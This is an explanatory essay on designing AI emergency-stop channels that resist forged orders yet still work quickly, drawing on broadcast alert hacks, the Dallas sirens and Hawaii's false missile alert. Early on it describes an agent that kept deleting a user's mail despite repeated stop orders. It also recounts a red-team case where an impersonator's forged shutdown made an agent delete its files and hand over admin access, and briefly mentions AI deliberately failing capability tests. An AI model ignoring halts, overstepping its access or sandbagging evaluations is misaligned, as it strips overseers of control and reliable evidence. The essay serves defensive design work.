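# Forged shutdown orders: keeping an AI emergency stop fast to use and hard to fake

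## Two ways an emergency stop can fail

An emergency stop halts a machine or process when something goes wrong, like the red button on an escalator. For an AI system, it may be a command to the software that runs the model, a message typed to the system itself, or a telephone call to the people who run the computers. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) describes shutdown as relatively straightforward for systems that run only in data centres. But before anyone cuts the power, the instruction has to arrive and its recipient has to decide whether it is genuine.

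Two cases made public in February 2026 show emergency stops failing in opposite ways. Both involve AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out tasks with real accounts and files. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira and colleagues (2026) tested agents on the chat service Discord. One researcher copied the display name of an agent's owner, opened a new private channel and ordered the agent to shut down. The agent complied, deleted its own files and handed over administrative access. It had refused the same person in an earlier channel, where it detected that the account number did not match, and several other attempts to pose as the owner had also failed.

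An emergency stop can also fail when a genuine order doesn't stop the agent. Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, had connected an agent called OpenClaw to an email inbox and told it to ask before acting. The inbox was so large that the software condensed its record of the conversation and dropped that instruction. In the exchange that Willison (2026) reproduced, Yue sent three orders to stop from a phone within about two minutes, but the agent kept deleting mail. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026), which relies on Yue's own account, Yue had to run to the computer and end the program there.

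A *halt order* is a message telling a system, or the people who run it, to stop or pause. The *halt channel* is everything the order passes through, from the person who decides to the machine that stops. In Yue's case, it ran through a phone, a messaging service and the agent's own reading of its messages. The Discord researcher sent a *forged halt order*, which is an order made to look genuine by somebody with no right to give it. It caused a *false halt*, a stop that should not have happened. An honest mistake can also cause a false halt. Yue experienced a *missed halt*, which happens when something blocks or delays a genuine halt order, or when the receiver disbelieves or ignores it.

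Making an emergency stop easier to reach tends to reduce failures to use it but increase misuse. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, finds this problem in escalator stop buttons. Washington's transit authority at first kept its buttons inconspicuous because officials feared that pranksters would press them and make riders fall. It ordered prominent signs only after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled the rider. Near Boston in February 2026, people walked past a trapped man for more than twenty minutes without pressing a marked button, and he died ten days later. The transit authority there then ran a campaign urging riders to use the buttons, and when the same escalator trapped someone else in July, it was stopped within about two minutes. But easy access also allows misuse. One British train operator counted 219 malicious uses of its passenger alarms in 2018, which caused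 more than 4,100 minutes of delay, or roughly 19 minutes each.

People who defend power grids and factories already treat both failures as possible goals of an attacker. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, keeps a public catalogue of intruders' techniques that includes a section on industrial control systems. Its entry *Unauthorized Command Message* (2020) covers an intruder who sends a machine an instruction it should not get. *Denial of Control* (2020) covers operators who temporarily cannot give instructions. The narrower *Block Operational Technology Message* (2026) is the closest match to a missed halt because it covers an intruder who keeps an operator's genuine command from arriving.

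Some incidents involve both kinds of failure. In 2017, attackers set off Dallas's tornado sirens, and staff at the emergency management headquarters could not turn them off. In the 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid, the intruders sent commands to substation breakers and also disabled the converters that carried the operators' commands. An attacker who wants a halt to last has good reason to forge the order to stop and then block the order to resume.

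Nuclear command faces the same dilemma. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* credits the political scientist Peter Feaver with the term "always/never", which means that the weapons should always launch when a legitimate authority orders it and never otherwise. In *On the Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons*, Feaver (2017) told a Senate committee that measures serving one goal can compromise the other. Giving lower ranks the power to launch protects against an enemy who strikes the leadership first, but it raises the risk that someone confused or unauthorised will use a weapon. Feaver saw no single best balance. The testimony also describes a "paradox of control", in which commanders impose cumbersome restrictions and subordinates invent workarounds that the commanders do not fully understand. A slow procedure for halting an AI encourages similar workarounds, and an informal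 shortcut between colleagues is easy to imitate.

The comparison has limits because a false halt, unlike a launch, can usually be reversed. An AI system also keeps running if it receives no order, while a weapon does nothing.

It is hard to tell which failure is more common with AI. Perez had two language models classify some 1,400 incidents of AI harm and found that in roughly 80 per cent of the 1,213 incidents retained, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop was possible but absent, legal authority or technical capacity was missing. This suggests that missed halts, or halts that nobody ordered, have been the larger problem so far. But the incidents come from a database of harms, which is less likely to include a service that somebody wrongly switched off for an afternoon.

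### Checking a single order

*Authentication* means checking that an order comes from its stated sender. Suppose a duty officer at an AI company sends the message "Halt service A" to the control software in a data centre.

If a stop command carries no proof of who sent it, anyone who can reach the control software can issue one. Electrical substations have run this way. Their protective devices send messages telling circuit breakers to open, which are in effect halt orders, and each must arrive within about 4 milliseconds. To save time, the designers left out the exchanges computers normally use to confirm a connection and resend lost data. *Anomaly Detection in IEC-61850 GOOSE Networks* (2026) points out that any device on the same network segment can therefore copy such a message or invent one.

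The officer could add a shared password to the order. This takes almost no time, but the password travels with the order, so anyone who reads one order can forge another. A shared-key code avoids this problem. The officer's computer combines the text of the order with a secret key to produce a short code, then sends only the text and the code. The control software holds the same key, repeats the calculation and checks that the codes match. *Evaluation of Real-Time Mitigation Techniques for Cyber Security* (2025) applies this procedure to breaker messages, with a fresh value in each calculation so that identical orders produce different codes.

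Anyone who can check such a code can also make one. In a substation, every device in a group holds the same key, and *Cyber Attacks Detection, Prevention, and Source Localization in Digital Substation Communication* (2025) warns that any of them can impersonate the others. Someone who steals the key from one device can send orders that all the others accept.

With a **digital signature**, the officer signs the order with a secret key that stays on the officer's own device, and the control software checks the signature with a matching public key. The public key cannot produce signatures, so an intruder who copies everything at the data centre still cannot sign an order.

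Signatures take longer to check than shared-key codes. An early version of the security standard for substation messages recommended a common type of signature called RSA, but each check took several milliseconds, and protection messages have a limit of 3 milliseconds. According to *A Lightweight and Post-Quantum Secure Framework for IEC 61869-9 Sampled Value Communication* (2026), the 2020 revision switched to shared-key codes for that reason. A few extra milliseconds matter little for an order that a person has to decide on and type, because the decision takes seconds or minutes.

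The key matters more. If a thief has it, forged orders look genuine until somebody tells every receiver to stop accepting that key. If the officer loses it, the control software rejects genuine orders, so a precaution against false halts causes a missed one. A spare key in a safe helps with loss but gives thieves a second target. Requiring several keyholders to agree (threshold approval) makes a single theft less damaging, but more people have to be reachable in an emergency. An intruder also doesn't always need to steal a key. The attackers in Ukraine gave their commands from the operators' own workstations, and MITRE's *Unauthorized Message* (2026) lists a campaign this year in which a group sent commands to industrial controllers using the manufacturers' programming software.

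A valid signature also leaves open when the officer sent the order. An eavesdropper can record Monday's genuine "Halt service A" and send it again on Friday, signature and all. This is **replay**, and there are two common remedies:

- *A timestamp.* The officer includes the time in the signed text, and the control software refuses anything older than, say, a minute. The check adds practically no delay, but if the two clocks drift apart, the software refuses genuine orders as well.
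- *A one-time number.* The control software refuses any number that it has accepted before. It has to remember them, including after a restart. Alternatively it can issue a new number on request for the officer to sign, which costs one extra exchange of messages and requires a working link in both directions.

The officer's signature has to cover the time or number. Substation messages already carry running counters, but without authentication a forger can fill in the next value.

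The slowest check is a **call-back**, in which staff confirm the order by contacting the supposed sender through a route they already know, such as the phone number in their own directory, rather than any number in the message. This can expose a stolen key, because the real officer can deny having sent the order. It can also take minutes, and if the officer is asleep or on a flight, staff must guess whether the order is real. MITRE's *Social Engineering* (2026) recommends extra verification for the approvals that impersonators commonly target, and notes that impersonators create a sense of urgency to get people to act. Genuine halt orders are also urgent, so staff can't use urgency to identify a forgery.

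### When nothing arrives

All of these checks need a message to examine, so even better signatures do not help when none arrives. The receiver cannot tell whether nobody has ordered a halt, a fault has lost the order, or somebody is jamming the link so that no message gets through. Jamming blocks a genuine halt if the receiver is designed to keep running without messages, and causes a false halt if it is designed to stop, in which case the attacker needs neither a key nor a forged order.

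Older industries have mostly chosen to stop when no signal arrives, a design known as *stop on silence*. Railway staff used to clip small explosive charges, called detonators, to the rail as a warning. Under the Metropolitan Railway's 1898 rule book, which Perez consulted, a driver who ran over one had to stop and, if no further signal followed, treat its absence as a danger signal. In many process plants, a loss of power or signal drives the equipment towards a safe state. Perez notes that this is dominant practice, though the technical standard does not require it. Stop on silence makes sense where stopping is safe, but a reactor that stops abruptly can release the material that the shutdown was meant to contain, so plants shut their equipment down in a set order.

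Regular "still here" messages make silence less ambiguous. Substation devices repeat their current state even when nothing has changed, so a gap indicates a fault or an attack. The receiver must still decide how to respond to the gap. The routine messages also need authentication, because otherwise an attacker could cut off the real sender and send fake ones.

MITRE suggests that the sender watch for commands that don't produce the expected change in the usual time, and keep another route open, such as a radio call to a technician who operates the equipment by hand. But if the system obeys an order from either route, a forger has two places to try, and if it waits for orders from both, an attacker can block a halt by jamming one.

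### Machine, staff and evidence

Someone who wants to cause a false shutdown can target the machine, the people who run it, or the information those people act on.

Signatures work best against forged messages to the machine, provided the machine's own software is sound. If an intruder has rewritten that software, the machine may accept any order or refuse them all. In 2017 investigators found malware, later named Triton, in a Saudi petrochemical plant. It was designed to reprogram the controllers that bring the plant to a safe state, and Perez reports that it was discovered only because it accidentally shut the plant down.

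An attacker can avoid the machine's checks altogether by forging a message to the staff. MITRE's *Social Engineering* describes intruders who pose as an executive, a colleague or a supplier to get someone else to act for them. If the night shift at a data centre believes an email from a supposed security chief, it will stop the service, and the control software will accept the command because the staff's credentials are valid. The protection therefore has to come before the staff act, from a call-back and a settled list of who may give such an order.

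Forged evidence is even harder to guard against, because the resulting order is genuine. The reporting half of MITRE's *Unauthorized Message* covers false readings from equipment. Readings that look normal can hide a danger, so operators don't halt the system when they should. Invented errors can distract them from the real problem or frighten them into stopping a healthy system. A call-back would only confirm that the officer really had decided to halt. An independent second measurement helps, and MITRE proposes comparing it with the first.

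Evidence can mislead even when nobody has forged it. At a DuPont plant in Texas in 2014, a gas release killed four workers after operators attributed high-pressure alarms to a familiar, long-standing fault. With AI, Perez stresses, the system itself may corrupt the evidence, for instance by deliberately failing a test of its abilities. People can also disagree about evidence in good faith, as Anthropic did when a US government directive led it to withdraw two models in June 2026.

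### The price of a false halt

How much checking is worthwhile depends partly on how much harm a wrong stop would do. OpenAI said in September 2026 that ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users, although Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* explains that the company's counting method can include one person several times. If the figure is accurate and each user opens the service only once a week, a one-hour halt would turn away about 7 million users on average, and more if people use it more often. Some would only have to wait, but a business that had built the model into its own service might have no alternative.

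That dependence affects genuine orders too. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue that an organisation may keep the legal authority and physical access needed to stop a system, yet find it increasingly difficult to use them because it has no workable alternative. Fear of a damaging false halt then makes a missed halt more likely, even when nobody has tampered with the channel. Independent fallback systems, and staff who still know how to do the work without the AI, make it less damaging either to halt the system or to leave it running.

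## Hacked emergency broadcasts in the United States

Emergency broadcasting has many of the same requirements as a halt channel. A warning has to reach thousands of stations within minutes, and they have to act on it without phoning the sender to check. The main network for such warnings in the United States is the Emergency Alert System, which grew out of Cold War plans for the president to address the public. State and local authorities now use it mostly for weather warnings and missing children. About 25,800 stations and other providers take part, according to *Modernization of the Nation's Alerting Systems* (2026), an order from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American broadcasting.

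### How an alert travels

A county official who wants to warn of a flood sends the alert to a computer system run by the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which adds a digital signature and distributes the alert over the internet. At each station, a dedicated alert unit collects the message, checks the signature with FEMA's public key and, if the alert covers the station's area, puts it on air. More than 2,000 federal, state, local and tribal authorities send alerts this way.

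The older route works without the internet. A station broadcasts the alert with a burst of sound that encodes the type of emergency, the area and the expiry time. Other stations monitor that broadcast. Their alert units decode the burst and, if the area matches, rebroadcast the alert to further stations. Engineers call this a daisy chain.

Nothing in the burst proves who sent it, so anyone who can get a valid one onto a monitored station can start the chain. Adding a signature is difficult partly because sound carries very little data. An expert council that advises the FCC calculated in 2018 that a signature could add 8.6 seconds to the opening of each alert. Every station repackages the alert before passing it on, so every station would have to sign it again. A chain of four transmissions could add about 34 seconds of delay.

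Each alert unit would also need a current certificate, which contains the sender's public key, for every station it might receive alerts from. Certificates typically expire after a year and the replacements come over the internet, so an outage could leave a station unable to verify a genuine warning. Older equipment is another obstacle. Emergency radios in homes and workplaces switch on when they detect the existing codes, and the FCC is still asking whether a signature would interfere with them. Some stations' alert units no longer receive software updates.

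These drawbacks would affect the relay route, which people need most when other communications have failed. APCO International, an association of public-safety communications officials, told the FCC that the relay's hardened transmission paths serve over 90 per cent of the population and keep working in disasters. The FCC decided to keep the relay for that reason, which means accepting a higher risk of false alerts to miss fewer real ones.

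The internet route also has a gap. Stations must reject an alert whose signature is invalid, but they may broadcast one that has no signature. When the FCC wrote that rule in 2018, many state and local authorities were not yet signing their alerts.

### The zombie alert of February 2013

On 11 February 2013, a garbled voice interrupted programmes on KRTV, a television station in Great Falls, Montana, and announced that the dead were leaving their graves and attacking the living. *FCC Issues EAS Security Warning* (2013), a client bulletin from the law firm Wiley Rein, reported that ten television stations in five states briefly carried the hoax.

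FEMA said that nobody had breached its central system. In Next TV's *Stations' Emergency Alert System Hacked, Warns of Zombies*, a manufacturer of alert units said the intruders had got through the stations' firewalls and logged in with factory passwords that the stations had never changed. The manufacturer had an interest in blaming its customers, but the president of Michigan's broadcasting association also suspected default passwords (Karoub and Brown, 2013, *Hacked alert systems warn of zombies*).

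FEMA's signature could not help because the intruders were already past the point where the unit checks it. Radio World quoted an engineer in Salt Lake City who found the local unit transmitting an alert but no record that it had received one by either route. The engineer kept the message off the main channels, but the unit had already forwarded it to secondary ones.

In Marquette, Michigan, station staff quickly noticed the message and disabled their alert system. A couple of viewers called to ask what was going on. In Great Falls, several people called the police to ask about zombies, according to NPR's *Montana TV Station Warns Of Attacking Zombies* (2013). The mild reaction is weak evidence of how people would respond to a believable forgery, such as the false warnings of a "radiological hazard" that another intruder later sent to cable subscribers.

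The FCC told stations to change their passwords, update their firewalls and look for forged alerts waiting in the queue. It told stations that could not change their passwords to unplug the unit from the internet. That would keep intruders out but also cut the station off from FEMA's signed alerts, leaving it with only the unauthenticated relay.

The next morning, the hoax spread without any hacking. Radio presenters in La Crosse, Wisconsin, played a recording of it as a joke. Their station was the primary one in the local emergency network, and the sounds in the recording triggered a television station's alert unit. Viewers heard the warning along with the presenters' laughter (Hubbuch, 2013, *TV zombie-attack warning a false alarm*). County dispatchers received no calls about it.

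A similar mistake spread further in October 2014, when a radio show syndicated to 82 stations played a recording of the 2011 national alert test. The FCC's *iHeartCommunications, Inc* (2015) describes how some stations' units did not check the date strictly enough to reject the message, which was nearly three years old. They retransmitted it as a live national alert, setting off false alerts in several states. The company behind the show paid a $1 million penalty and agreed to turn on strict time checks in its own units. No attacker was involved, and a check that the equipment already supported would have stopped the replay.

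### The Dallas sirens of April 2017

Dallas's 156 outdoor sirens are separate from the Emergency Alert System. The city sets them off by radio to send people indoors in dangerous weather. On 7 April 2017, an intruder activated all of them. They sounded from 11:42 p.m. until 1:17 a.m. in about 15 cycles of 90 seconds each, according to the Associated Press' *Dallas Emergency Siren System Hacked*.

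Dallas officials first blamed the sirens on a malfunction. They later told WFAA (2017), a local television station, that the intruder had used radio rather than a computer network, and that staff had not set the system to encrypt its signal. The city did not publish the method. Radio security experts quoted in Computerworld's *Hacked Dallas sirens get extra encryption to fend off future attacks* suspected that somebody had recorded the signal from a test earlier that week and played it back. Encryption alone would not have stopped such a replay. The City of Dallas' *City Manager update on outdoor warning siren system* (2017) mentions extra encryption and unspecified "other security measures".

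Reuters' *Computer hack sets off 156 emergency sirens across Dallas* (2017) reported that engineers had to manually shut down the radio system and the repeaters that pass its signal along to silence the sirens. The forged command therefore also left the city unable to use the sirens for real warnings for at least part of the weekend. The sirens were working again by Monday, a few hours before forecasters expected hail and damaging winds.

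The false alarm also strained the emergency phone line. Dallas received about 4,400 calls between 11:30 p.m. and 3 a.m., roughly twice what it normally gets in a whole night, and the longest wait was six minutes. In its Monday bulletin, the city asked people not to call if they heard sirens and promised to post information on social media. That would protect the phone line, but residents would have to look elsewhere to learn whether a siren was genuine.

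In March 2019, an attacker set off the emergency sirens in DeSoto and Lancaster, two cities just south of Dallas, at about 2:30 a.m., and crews took around 40 minutes to shut them down. CBS News' *North Texas Cities Say Emergency Warning Sirens That Went Off Overnight* reported that neither city's sirens were working afterwards. The next day the National Weather Service issued a severe thunderstorm warning and officials told people to seek shelter, but the sirens were still not working, according to Smart Cities Dive. In a statement published by the Ellis County Press, DeSoto said that restoring them during the storm had "proved to be unsafe". The city still had a separate telephone alert service, but no working sirens to warn people outdoors.

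### Hijacked radio links in November 2025

Within three days in November 2025, intruders took over the audio of KFNC, a sports station serving Houston, Texas, and WRIQ, a public station serving Richmond, Virginia. They broke into the link that carries a station's programmes from the studio to the transmitter, so they did not need to touch the alert units.

The FCC blamed the hacks on poorly secured devices from the Swiss company Barix, which broadcasters use to send audio over the internet. The attackers reconfigured the devices to play their own audio instead of the station's (Avett and Sharbaugh, 2025, *FCC Alerts Broadcasters of Cybersecurity Threat*). In Houston, fake alert tones and a racist song interrupted the broadcast of an American football game.

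Both stations were running on backup systems, Media Confidential (2025) reported. KFNC was using its backup transmitter site, and the Virginia station's backup audio source had switched on automatically after detecting silence. Any halt channel that switches to a backup route when the first goes quiet faces a similar risk. If the backup route is less secure, an attacker can take control of it in advance and then wait for an outage or cause one.

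Staff at the Houston station shut down the compromised feed and restored normal programming within the hour, according to Radio Ink's *FCC Issues Cybersecurity Warning After Houston Barix Hack*. Talkers' *Gow Communications' KFNC, Houston Hacked; Racist Content Broadcast* reproduced the station's message thanking listeners who had helped by posting about the strange broadcast. Infosecurity Magazine's *FCC Warns of Hackers Hijacking Radio Equipment For False Alerts* noted that some stations in that wave of attacks learned of the problem only from their audience.

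According to the same article, there were no reports of wider disruption. The FCC described the tones as "actual or simulated", a difference that affects how far an attack can spread. Simulated tones may frighten listeners, but other stations' units repeat a message only if it contains codes they accept.

### The FCC's advice and its new rules

In a November 2025 notice, the FCC recommended that broadcasters install security updates, replace default passwords and put connected equipment behind firewalls. It also asked them to monitor their alert units for unauthorised activity and report intrusions to the FCC and the FBI. These steps were all voluntary. The FCC had already urged stations to update or secure their equipment in 2020 and 2022, but successful attacks continued into 2026.

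In June 2026 the FCC made three of these precautions mandatory, with a deadline 60 days after the order's publication in the Federal Register:

- Stations must replace default passwords with strong ones, or use another method of authentication that is good enough to prevent unauthorised access.
- They must promptly test and install manufacturers' security updates.
- They must use a firewall or a separate network so that only authorised people and devices can manage the equipment remotely.

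The rules cover alert units as well as studio links and other remotely managed equipment in the programme chain. NCTA, a cable industry association, wanted the rules to cover only alert units, but they would then not have applied to the 2025 attacks.

There was good evidence that voluntary advice had not worked. In the national test of October 2023, about 23 per cent of alert units ran outdated software or no longer received regular updates. REC Networks, which submitted comments on the needs of small stations, had found 730 servers where anyone on the internet could reach the login page of one common model.

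In 2022 the FCC proposed that every station write a full cybersecurity plan and certify it each year, which it estimated would cost a total of $21 million a year. Broadcasters objected mainly to the cost. National Public Radio said the estimate was too low by a factor of ten or more, and Native Public Media put the cost of preparing and carrying out a plan at tens of thousands of dollars. The FCC largely agreed, admitting that it had counted the time needed to write the plans but not the cost of carrying them out, and it dropped the requirement.

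The FCC expects the three narrower rules to cost at most $26 million a year, based on ten hours of work per participant. That averages about $1,000 per participant, although a station that has to hire somebody to install a firewall could pay more. The FCC calculated that the rules would cover their cost if they prevented a disruption equal to 0.00009 per cent of national output, but this calculation does not estimate how many attacks they would prevent.

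The National Association of Broadcasters had argued that the FCC should contact the stations with outdated equipment instead of regulating every station. The FCC answered that it could not inspect thousands of stations one by one. It also refused to exempt small stations, because they are often easier targets and some could pass a false alert to other stations. In June 2026 the association welcomed the final rules as "reasonable safeguards" (NAB, 2026).

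The FCC left out several of its earlier proposals. Stations do not have to use a second login factor or replace equipment that its manufacturer no longer supports. The FCC also declined to make stations and mobile networks report intrusions, because another federal agency was preparing its own reporting rules. It exempted mobile phone alerts from the new security requirements because there had been no reports of successful attacks on them. The lack of reports would be stronger evidence if the FCC required the networks to report attacks.

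The FCC has proposed that stations reject any internet alert without a valid signature, and it has asked for comments on whether the over-the-air relay could carry signatures too. Its advisory council had warned that signature checks might delay alerts or cause equipment to reject genuine ones. The FCC responded by citing the 2023 test, in which only 23 of 20,682 participants (about 0.1 per cent) reported signature problems. This is encouraging for the internet route, but a planned test is weaker evidence of how the checks would work in a disaster that cuts connections. Signatures would also not have prevented Hawaii's false missile alert of 2018, because an authorised employee sent it.

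### Relaying a halt order

The attackers in both 2013 and 2025 got in through equipment at individual stations, while FEMA's central system stayed secure. An AI company could have a similar problem. Even if it protects the signing key at headquarters well, an intruder who can log in to the control software at one data centre can enter a stop command there directly. Securing a handful of large data centres is manageable, but if hundreds of outside businesses run copies of the model, the halt channel depends on the security of each of them, including those without security staff.

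Automatic relaying spreads a genuine halt order quickly, but if each site accepts whatever its neighbour forwards, a forgery accepted at one site can stop them all. Computer networks can avoid this more easily than broadcasters can, because they have room to carry the original order and its signature unchanged. Each site can then check that the order came from headquarters, whichever site forwarded it. A compromised site could not forge an order that the others would accept, but it could still block a genuine one, so important sites need more than one route for receiving orders.

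Sites also need a way to cancel a forged order and block its sender while keeping the receiver on. Dallas had to switch its receiver off. If a company keeps an unsigned method for outages, such as a telephone call, it can limit the damage from a forgery by having each unsigned order stop only the site that receives it and not relaying the order automatically to other sites.

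## Hawaii's false missile alert of 2018

On the morning of 13 January 2018, people across Hawaii received a warning by phone, television and radio to take shelter from an incoming ballistic missile. The alert was false. An employee of the Hawaii Emergency Management Agency, not a hacker, had sent it during a drill, and the agency took 38 minutes to send a correction to the same phones.

The state had spent much of 2017 preparing for a possible North Korean attack. The Hawaii Emergency Management Agency's *Frequently Asked Questions with Answers Ballistic Missile Preparedness* (2017) gave the expected timing. US Pacific Command, the military headquarters for the region, would notify the state about 5 minutes after a launch. The state would warn the public within another 2 minutes, leaving people less than 12 to 15 minutes before impact.

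### A drill that sounded real

Wiley (2018) presented the early findings of the FCC's investigation in *False Emergency Alert in Hawaii*, and Oliveira (2018) reported to the state in *False Ballistic Missile Alert Investigation for January 13, 2018*. Their timelines of the morning differ by about a minute.

The midnight shift supervisor decided to run an unannounced drill during the 8 a.m. shift change, because an attack would be difficult to respond to then. The incoming supervisor thought the drill was only for the staff going home, and so was not in the watch room when it began.

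At 8:05 the midnight supervisor phoned the room, pretending to be Pacific Command, and played a recording. It began and ended with "exercise, exercise, exercise", but it also included the sentence "this is not a drill". Wiley treated this as a departure from the agency's drill script. Oliveira found that the supervisor had recorded the notification from the agency's checklist manual, and recommended removing the live-attack phrases from the drill version. That suggests the manual was partly at fault.

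The other officers who heard the call understood that it was an exercise. The officer at the alert terminal later reported in writing hearing "this is not a drill" but not the word "exercise". Wiley could not fully judge this claim because the officer refused to speak to the FCC, but noted that the officer had correctly remembered the contradictory sentence. Colleagues told Oliveira that the officer had confused drills with real events at least twice before.

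Fortune (2018) reported that the agency's head at first described the alert as an errant mouse click. A clearer menu can help prevent that kind of mistake, but it does little to stop an officer who believes a missile is coming and means to send the live alert.

The drill also brought the officer within two clicks of sending a live alert. Staff simulated most steps on the checklist, such as sounding the sirens, but they did send a test message to FEMA. They used the same software, login and drop-down menu for tests and live alerts, and the same prompt, "Are you sure that you want to send this Alert?", appeared for both. At 8:07 the officer selected the live alert and clicked "yes".

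### Thirty-eight minutes

Wiley's timeline continues as follows:

- *8:08.* The sending officer's own phone sounded the alert, and the room realised that it had gone out to the public.
- *8:09 to 8:10.* The agency's director told the governor that the alert was false. The agency confirmed with Pacific Command that there had been no launch, and informed the Honolulu police.
- *8:12.* Staff cancelled further transmission of the alert.
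- *8:13 to 8:26.* They contacted county agencies and broadcasters, while calls from the public clogged the agency's phone lines.
- *8:20.* The agency posted on Facebook and Twitter that there was no threat. The governor repeated this at 8:24, and later explained the delay by saying that he had not known his Twitter password.
- *8:27 to 8:30.* Staff discussed which type of alert they could use for a correction, then phoned FEMA, which agreed with their choice within 45 seconds.
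- *8:31.* A manager logged in and began creating the correction.
- *8:45.* The correction went out to phones and broadcasters.

A real missile would have struck at about 8:19, according to an Associated Press timeline (2018). The agency's first public correction came a minute later.

Staff knew within about two minutes that the alert was false, so the delay was in correcting it. One person had sent the alert with one login and a stored message. The cancellation at 8:12 kept the alert from reaching phones that had been off or out of range, but it did not notify people who had already read it. Staff needed a new alert to tell them it was false, and nobody had prepared one.

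The 20-step checklist covered a missile that missed or failed to arrive, but not an alert sent by mistake. Planning staff had already noticed that it needed an "all clear" message. Oliveira concluded that the official correction would not have been delayed if they had developed one in the previous two months. Hara (2018), in *All-Hazards Preparedness Improvement Action Plan and Report*, added that the checklist had no step for telling the agency's press officer.

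Staff also wrongly believed that they had to consult FEMA before issuing a correction. According to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser, the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, FEMA's parent department, later confirmed that the state needed no approval. This mistake seems to have caused less delay than the missing message. Staff first tried to phone FEMA at 8:26 and had an answer by about 8:31, but creating and issuing the correction took another 14 minutes.

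A supervisor told the officer who had mistakenly sent the alert to cancel it, but the officer did nothing, so a colleague took over the mouse. Meanwhile the agency's website received more than 40,000 hits in three minutes and crashed five minutes later. Mobile networks were so overloaded that senior officials could not reach one another.

### A genuine sender with a false belief

FEMA's authentication could not catch the mistake. The officer was entitled to send alerts and used the agency's real software and a valid login.

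Most broadcasters and all four national mobile carriers serving Hawaii passed the alert on within seconds. McGinnis (2018) told a Senate committee in *Hawaii False Missile Alert* that broadcasters and carriers have no discretion to question an alert under either the broadcast or the phone system.

It would have been better to check the phone call that started the drill. Calling Pacific Command back before sending the alert would probably have exposed the mistake, since Pacific Command knew there had been no launch. In a real attack, though, the call would use up some of the 12 to 15 minutes left for taking shelter, and somebody at a busy military headquarters would have to answer it.

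### What the state changed, and the price of a second person

The agency suspended its missile drills and prepared a correction message. It decided that supervisors must be told in advance about any future drill, and asked its software supplier to separate tests more clearly from live alerts. It also required two officers to log in and approve every test and every alert. Hara found that some shifts had already required two people for missile alerts, but the software could not enforce this rule.

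McGinnis testified that a second sign-off would have prevented the false alert, because only one officer believed the attack was real. That is persuasive for that morning, but a second person adds less protection when both people rely on the same misleading message. If the recording had left out the word "exercise", several officers might have believed it, and two of them could have approved the alert.

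The delay the rule adds depends on where the second person is. A colleague at the next desk may need only seconds. A one-minute wait would use 7 to 8 per cent of the 12 to 15 minutes before impact. If only two people are on duty and one leaves the room, the other cannot send a real warning. This was a practical concern in Hawaii, where the warning centre had four vacant posts.

The delivery of an alert may matter more than its approval. RAND's *Deadly Delay* (2018) cited indications that a phone alert could sometimes take 12 to 15 minutes to arrive, so a missile with a 20-minute flight might land first. McGinnis's later evidence about the carriers is more reassuring, although some people in Hawaii never received the alert.

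At the federal level, the FCC advised agencies not to use the phrase "this is not a drill" when practising, according to the Associated Press' *Botched Hawaii Missile Alert Prompts Advice on Alert Drills* (2018). It also required broadcasters and other participants to report a false alert within 24 hours of discovering it, according to the law firm Kelley Drye's *FCC Adopts Rule Changes to Improve Emergency Alert Reliability*.

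In December 2019 Congress gave the federal government primary authority over public missile alerts. The law, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Integrated public alert and warning system* (2020), also gave FEMA a year to set minimum requirements for state and local agencies. These had to cover whether one person may send an alert alone, how to test without sending one by accident, and what to tell the public after a false alert.

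### How people reacted, and whether they would believe the next alert

Many people tried to check the warning before the state corrected it. Murthy, Krishna and colleagues (2019), in *Public Health Emergency Risk Communication and Social Media Reactions*, analysed 5,880 original tweets from the 38 minutes before the correction and 8,650 from the 38 minutes after it. Before the correction, people expressed fear, passed the warning on and asked whether it was real. Afterwards, some blamed the authorities, complained that they had not known how to shelter, or asked how they could trust another alert. The researchers did not report how common each theme was, so their work is evidence that some people distrusted the alerts, but not of how many did.

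In *Death was not in the agenda for the day* (2019), DeYoung, Sutton and colleagues surveyed volunteers recruited through social media and email. Respondents described looking for more information and watching what other people did. Hawaii Public Radio reported that 16 per cent had seen and shared a tweet by Tulsi Gabbard, then a member of Congress for Hawaii, saying that the alarm was false. Recruiting through social media probably inflated that figure.

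The psychologists Nickolas Jones and Roxane Cohen Silver examined tweets by almost 15,000 users who followed Hawaiian organisations, from six weeks before the alert to three weeks after it, according to the British Psychological Society. UC Irvine's *Tweets show lingering fear after Hawaii’s false missile alert* reported that expressed anxiety rose by 3.4 per cent every 15 minutes until the correction. For some people, it stayed high for at least two days after the correction.

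Fear and anger after a false alarm do not necessarily lead people to ignore the next warning. DeYoung said in the University of Georgia's *Don't panic* that disaster research generally does not find this effect. But respondents to the Hawaii survey said they would be more likely to trust a future tsunami warning than a future missile warning, so a false alarm may do the most damage to trust in the type of alert that failed. Hara judged that the incident had "severely degraded" public trust in the agency and its warning systems, but this was an official's assessment rather than a measurement.

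The Hawaii studies cannot show whether the false alarm made people less likely to respond to a later missile alert, because none of them observed another one. Murthy and colleagues' data ended at 9:24 that morning, Jones and Silver's ended three weeks later, and DeYoung and colleagues asked people about their own expectations. People also doubt alerts when there has been no recent false alarm. In 2005 a mistaken broadcast ordered the evacuation of all of Connecticut, and residents stayed where they were.

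The staff who receive AI halt orders would be a much smaller group than the public, and a company could explain to each of them why a false halt happened. But they might see many more drills and false orders than an ordinary citizen does. The public's reaction in Hawaii is a less relevant warning for them than the Texas chemical plant, where operators attributed dangerous pressure readings to a familiar fault.

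### Drills and withdrawals in a halt channel

An AI emergency stop needs drills that nobody can mistake for real orders. In Hawaii, telling the drill from a real alert depended on which words an officer heard over a speakerphone. A company could sign its practice orders with a separate key that the live control software rejects. Staff could also practise on a separate system with its own login and a different screen colour, so that choosing the wrong menu item during a drill would not shut down a live system.

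Such a drill does not test the live channel, however. The company could test it by occasionally sending a real halt order to a spare system that no customer uses. Staff can still practise without notice, as long as the supervisors on both shifts know in advance.

The drill label needs authentication too. If an attacker can convince staff that a genuine halt order is only a drill, the staff may keep working and miss the halt.

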